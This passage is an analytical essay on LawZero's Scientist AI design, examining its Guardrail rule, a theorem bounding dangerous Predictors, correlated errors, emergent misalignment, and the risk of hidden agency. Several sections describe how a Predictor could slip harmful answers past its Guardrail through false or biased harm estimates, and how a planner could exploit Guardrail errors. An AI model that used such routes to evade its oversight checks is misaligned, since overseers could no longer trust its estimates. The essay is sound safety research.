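In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user receives that answer. If the chance of harm without an answer is 2%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by 21, raising the log-odds by 3.0. A Guardrail set to block any doubling of the odds has a threshold α of 0.69, so it withholds the answer.

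Using log-odds makes the rule sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.001% to 0.1% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point but raises the log-odds by 4.6. The rule also depends on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false for a system that people rely on for flood warnings.

A Predictor can get harmful answers past this rule by giving false estimates. Bengio and colleagues therefore define danger using the honest posterior instead of the Predictor's own estimates. They call the Predictor dangerous if letting people use it behind its Guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. For example, if using it raises the honest probability of a dam disaster from 0.1% to 0.5%, the log-odds rise by 1.6, so the Predictor is dangerous when A_safe is 1.

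This definition does not mention goals. It covers a network that causes the disaster through a widespread bad habit, but not one with a hidden aim that it cannot achieve. A theorem about dangerous Predictors can therefore show that harm is improbable, but not that hidden agency is absent. Its guarantee is also limited by the accuracy of the honest posterior. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, the posterior will miss it, and a Predictor that also misses it can count as safe.

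### The bound and its proof

The central result is Theorem 5.26, which limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues sort all Predictors into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the honest posterior. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialized networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. At every training step, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its value at initialization.

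The proof adds up the bands. If P(B) is the probability that the network is in band B at some step of training, then

P(dangerous) = Σ P(B) × P(dangerous | B) ≤ Σ P(B) × C_bad × R_shell = C_bad × R_shell

The last step holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

Suppose 70% of training runs end in a band where one random network in a billion is dangerous, and 30% end in a band where four in a billion are. If C_bad is 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 1.9 in 10 million. The theorem's simpler bound is 4 in 10 million.

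The proof uses no facts about neural networks or honesty. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is only algebra once one accepts the limit on C_bad, and that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The safety argument therefore depends entirely on the reasons for thinking both numbers are small.

Those arguments depend on each other. In his 2025 talk, Bengio used Go to illustrate rarity. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves, random play finds a winning strategy with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argued that predictors with dangerous agency are similarly rare. But developers routinely train programs that win at Go, because the training rewards winning. In the theorem's terms, training can multiply the frequency of a rare behaviour by something like 10²⁰⁰ if a signal favours that behaviour. Rarity protects people only if training has no such signal,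 so the safety argument also needs consequence-invariance.

Architecture plays a smaller role in the argument. Every Predictor in the theorem, dangerous or not, is stateless, has narrow outputs and operates behind a Guardrail. These constraints affect which harms are possible, but the claim that danger is improbable rests on training and rarity. That is why Bengio and colleagues treat statelessness as only an additional mitigation.

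An appendix offers a weaker result that does not depend on C_bad being small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, and the system becomes as safe as that posterior would be behind the same Guardrail. This still assumes that the posterior's answers would stay within A_safe over a whole deployment. The result also describes only the limit of training, and real developers stop before reaching it.

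### Ten thousand errors at once

In the mental-health chatbot example, the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ holds only if a network's 10,000 errors are independent. The theorem uses the actual fraction of networks that make all 10,000 errors, regardless of how the errors are correlated.

How far the actual fraction could be from that figure is easy to calculate in a standard model of correlated errors, the beta-binomial. Each error still occurs in 1% of networks, but a network that makes one error is more likely to make the others:

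| Correlation between any two errors | Fraction of networks making all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 0.1 | About 10⁻³² |
| 0.3 | About 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.5 | About 10⁻⁶ |

A correlation of 0.1 removes almost all of the exponent, although the resulting probability of 10⁻³² would still be reassuring. At 0.5, about one network in a million makes every error. If training made such networks 1,000 times more common, the bound would be about one in 1,000, which is far too high for a catastrophe. These figures come from a simple model, and the true correlation for a Predictor's harm estimates is unknown.

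Bengio and colleagues support their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each query. Predictors in the same loss band have arrows of about the same length, and a Predictor is dangerous only if enough of its arrow points in directions that help cause H. If the space has a million directions and 10,000 of them help cause H, an arrow that points at random has about 1% of its squared length in those 10,000. If danger requires 5%, the paper's formula puts the fraction of dangerous Predictors below about 10⁻⁸⁹⁶⁶.

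This figure assumes that arrows point in all directions equally often. If a typical network's errors already had 5% of their squared length in the harmful directions, the bound would disappear. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their exponent can collapse when harmful errors line up with "flat" directions, in which networks can vary a lot with little effect on the loss. They expect dangerous errors to affect the loss more than that, but do not prove it.

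### One feature behind many answers

A single internal feature can shift thousands of answers together, as the server-contract rule can. In the chess network Leela, one change to a late layer corrected most of the forgotten puzzles at once. A calculation that treated those failures as independent would have made this result seem impossible.

The evidence from language models is more worrying. Bengio and colleagues cite *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which reports that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. In the experiments on subliminal learning, training on lists of numbers changed which animal a model named as its favourite. In both cases, training on one kind of data changed answers to other kinds of question, as one would expect if the same weights help produce all the answers.

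The Guardrail compares two estimates, so an error that affects both equally cancels out, but a feature that makes every reply seem less influential would shrink the difference between them. Suppose the honest probability of harm is 0.5% if the system withholds a reply and 1.5% if it releases it, an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds. A Predictor that underestimates the effect of text on people by half would give an increase of 0.55, and the Guardrail would release the reply. A network could learn this bias without any hidden agency, because it has little data on such effects, and the bias could still let through all 10,000 harmful replies.

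Training should penalize this habit, since the 2026 design requires a minimum share of safety-relevant queries. But the penalty may be small. With the −log penalty from the lawn example, the false estimate for releasing the reply adds about 0.002 nats to the loss per query. If 1% of training queries are of this kind, the average loss rises by only 0.00002 nats, which a slight improvement elsewhere could offset. Developers could make the penalty 50 times larger by giving these queries half the total weight in training.

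Defenders of the design can reply that the misaligned language models had very different training. Those models had first learned to imitate text by people with goals, so a narrow task might bring out a trait that was already present. The Scientist AI starts from random weights, treats text as evidence about its authors, and gets no reward for the effects of its answers. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer harmful features, but they don't make the errors independent, because a Predictor's answers share weights under any training method.

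LawZero may also struggle to afford training from random weights. According to the summary of Rob Wiblin's April 2026 podcast interview with Bengio, LawZero has about $35 million in funding, while a frontier-scale model costs billions. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pretrained language model as an experiment, which could provide evidence about the benefits of their method. The theorem could still apply to such a system, but R_shell would measure how many pretrained models are dangerous at the start. Nobody could argue that the starting network had no goals to imitate.

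### What independent training runs could show

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to falsify the rarity claim. Researchers would train many networks from independent random starts, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous Predictors. Finding many dangerous Predictors within a narrow range of loss would count against a small R_shell.

Such a finding in trained networks would not show which assumption had failed, because dangerous Predictors might have been common at initialization or training might have made them common. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to sample random networks from the same loss band. But almost every random network makes poor predictions, so very few would fall into the low-loss bands where training ends. The paper suggests using methods from statistical physics for sampling rare states. One is a form of training with added noise, which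 moves among networks of similar loss instead of settling on one.

A second test would check whether training could select dangerous networks by accident. Researchers would compare networks with similar loss and see whether information available to the optimizer, such as gradients or the curvature of the loss, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, C_bad could be large even without a reward for consequences.

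Failing to find a dangerous network would be weak evidence of safety. If 300 independent runs produced none, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs, which is feasible only for small networks. To decide which networks were dangerous, the researchers would also need to know the honest posterior. They could calculate it in a toy world like the wet lawn, but they would have to argue that a large network behaves the same way.

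Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. Bengio answered that people could examine the conditions in his forthcoming paper. He described them as sufficient for safety and perhaps stronger than necessary. Examining the conditions shows which claims need evidence, but the evidence has to come from experiments of this kind.

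### A predictor that models itself

A more basic objection is that a capable predictor may turn into an agent because agents predict well. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a commenter objected that its examples assumed an advanced agent already trapped in a box. Developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from it. The reply was that this fitting may itself select a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

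The commenter is right that fitting past data does not directly reward steering the future. The reply depends on a search for good predictions turning into a search that selects answers for their effects. But a general planner could help a network forecast what a company or a government will do without influencing which forecast the network gives.

The Scientist AI design shortens that step because it requires the Predictor to model its own influence. To run the Guardrail, the Predictor must estimate what will happen if the system releases a particular answer. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator that accounts for its own influence may have an incentive to select outputs that make its estimates come true. Their solution, as with published forecasts, is to ask about each possible answer separately, so that training never rewards the choice among them. They say that evaluating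 these hypothetical cases accurately is still an open problem.

This is a sound way to separate a forecast from a choice in the training objective. But the network already calculates each answer's effects, and a hidden aim would need only a little extra machinery to use that calculation. This weakens the argument that such an aim must be complicated and therefore rare. Bengio and colleagues again rely on the penalty for coordinated errors and on the rarity of networks that make them, so their answer to the objection also depends on R_shell and C_bad.

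### Beliefs that the answers leave out

A network can also contain information that it does not report. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that some training strategies cannot guarantee a solution.

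In one of their examples, engineers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a training set in which every label is right. The system could learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what a human engineer would say about it. Both policies get perfect scores in training, but they give different answers about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training strategy does not favor any of the systems that perform equally well on the training data, it may produce one that simulates the engineer. The problem is worse if the labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, because every system that performs optimally will then learn to reproduce the evaluator's judgments.

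Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like the 2025 Scientist AI. The 2026 design separates claims from facts to avoid the tie between the two policies, though it is uncertain how well this works for facts that no record settles. If the conversion step also regularly mistook one prestigious journal's claims for direct measurements when preparing the data, the Predictor could learn that pattern and apply it to false claims.

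The impossibility theorem concerns certainty, while Bengio and colleagues claim only that failure is improbable, so the two results are compatible. In his 2025 talk, Bengio also argued that safety requires less than full access to a network's beliefs. With enough data and computation, people should be able to trust a system when it expresses high confidence, even though it may fail to report something it has learned. If it is uncertain whether an action is harmful, the Guardrail can block the action. This works as long as the network expresses uncertainty when it fails to report what it has learned. The Guardrail would not block a harmful action if the network had learned of the danger but confidently gave it a low probability. The argument implies that such cases are rare at finite computation, but it does not rule them out.

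### Several Predictors, and agents built on them

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. It applies to only one Predictor at a time. If ten Predictors each raised the odds of a disaster by 50%, and the effects multiplied, together they would raise the odds about 58-fold, even if each stayed within its own limit.

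The paper also excludes agents built on top of the Predictor, though LawZero plans to build them. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that one can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose actions based on the answers. He believes a modified version of the training can give such an agent similar guarantees. The agency would be explicit because people would specify the goals.

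A planner of this kind could make isolated mistakes matter much more. Suppose the Predictor badly underestimates the harm of one action in 1,000, at random and without any hidden aim. A person who proposes a single action will rarely encounter the error. A planner that compares 10,000 actions will find about ten that are misjudged this way, and if those also look the most effective, it will choose one. Bengio acknowledged in 2025 that developers would have to design agents not to exploit weaknesses in the Guardrail.
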